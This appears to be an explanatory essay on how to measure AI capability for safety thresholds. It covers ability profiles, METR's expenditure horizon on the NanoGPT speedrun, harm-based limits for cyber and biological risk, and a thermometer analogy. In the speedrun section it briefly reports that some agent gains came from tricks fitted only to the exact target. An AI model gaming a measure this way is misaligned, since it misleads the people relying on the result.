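Judging by the averages, the model can do both tasks, but it will probably fail task B. In the study, the method correctly predicted success or failure about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o. It also showed that a benchmark of civil service questions, meant to test logic, also required specialist knowledge.

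OpenAI's records suggest that such differences matter in real work. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models, so an average would describe none of these jobs well.

Ability profiles mainly reduce false alarms, because a strength in one ability can't hide a weakness in another. They can also catch a model that is dangerous in one respect but mediocre overall, which a comparison with the median human might miss. But the study used mostly short questions, so it can't show that the predictions hold for weeks of office work. A profile also misses any ability that nobody has written a scale for, and its levels are only ordinal.

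### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed another measure in July 2026, the "expenditure horizon", for problems where the result can keep getting better. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make cheap gains quickly and then get stuck, so they do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. If an agent has gained 1% after spending $1,000, it is ahead of a human, who would have gained 0.4% for the same money. If it has gained only 1% after spending $2,500, the two are level, and $2,500 is the agent's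 expenditure horizon.

Six AI models worked on the problem with budgets of up to about $10,000 each. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for this exact target.

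The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | $120 | $160 |
| **$2,500** | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| **$10,000** | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With a threshold of $1,000, both models would fail in the first row and pass in the other two. Their order also changes in the first row, though the difference there is tiny.

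The results may also understate what AI could do. The agents ran many wasteful experiments, which accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, although METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The test also measured agents working alone, while researchers usually work with them.

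Redwood Research gives a much more favourable figure for AI, estimating that current models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. The two results are compatible because a model can be very cheap on work it can do and still find little to improve in a program experts have been refining for two years.

The expenditure horizon reduces false alarms from lucky results and from gains that cost more than they are worth. It also gives credit for partial progress, so it is less likely than a pass-or-fail test to miss a model's improvement. But it works only where progress is fairly smooth and easy to measure. And if agents stop falling behind people at large budgets, the two curves no longer cross, so there is no horizon to report. This could happen when AI research becomes automated, which is when observers would most need a measure. METR suggests switching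 to the cost of each further 1% gain.

### Measuring harm and use

Some thresholds could do without a measure of general intelligence. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose basing limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

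Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so AI has added $25 million.

The proposal also adjusts for how a company releases the model, which no capability score can show. If giving access only to trusted customers cuts the added harm from $25 million to $5 million, and letting anyone download the model raises it to $75 million, a limit of $50 million would allow the first release but not the second.

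Current company policies on cyber risk are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on additional harm, while OpenAI's is based on what a model can do, so a model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold, though it still tests for cyber ability.

The data for setting such a limit are weak. Anterola and colleagues estimate that global cybercrime causes $500 billion in losses a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A limit of a 1% increase would be $5 billion based on the first figure and $166 million based on the second. The researchers call their other cyber numbers illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any limit.

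Basing a threshold on harm reduces false alarms from models that score highly but give attackers little practical help. It can also catch a modest ability that does damage because many people use it. Observers could still miss a crossing when the harm is rare and catastrophic, since good data might come only after a disaster.

Anterola and colleagues would base the threshold for automated AI research on the pace of progress, as Anthropic does. OpenAI also reports more direct signs. In October 2026, its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, double the rate in March. That month, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. To keep their coding agents for three months, researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff.

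OpenAI wants the law to require every laboratory to publish indicators of this kind. They would help correct false alarms from benchmarks, which Naam thinks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. But spending on AI isn't the same as getting results from it, and usage figures will tend to show a threshold crossing late because people may take months to start using an ability that a model already has.

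### Lessons from the thermometer

These measures can improve particular decisions, but they don't provide a unit for measuring capability. Lewis suggests people may have to wait for a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature, or stop treating capability as a single quantity.

The history of the thermometer suggests that there are alternatives to waiting for a theory. The philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that early experimenters couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without knowing the true temperature, which is what the thermometer was supposed to measure.

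Researchers improved temperature measurement by correcting one thing at a time. They chose the boiling point of water as a fixed point, found that it varied with air pressure and the type of vessel, and then specified the conditions more carefully. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he could choose air thermometers without relying on any theory of heat.

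In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature based on the theory of heat engines, which scientists had developed partly by using imperfect thermometers. He and James Joule then used experiments on gases to work out how far the air thermometer departed from a revised version of that definition, so the theory helped to correct such thermometers.

AI researchers could already apply Regnault's test by building the same measure from two separate sets of tasks. The results so far are not encouraging, since time horizons differed a lot between WeirdML and METR's tasks, and changed when METR enlarged its set of tasks. Researchers could also keep some old models and tasks as fixed points and rerun them whenever they change a scale.

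The comparison with temperature is limited because companies can train their models for a popular benchmark. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, and capability may not be. Even so, a theory of several abilities could improve along with its tests. If researchers use a model's profile to predict that it will do a job and it fails, they can look for a demand that their scales left out, add it, and see whether their next predictions are better.
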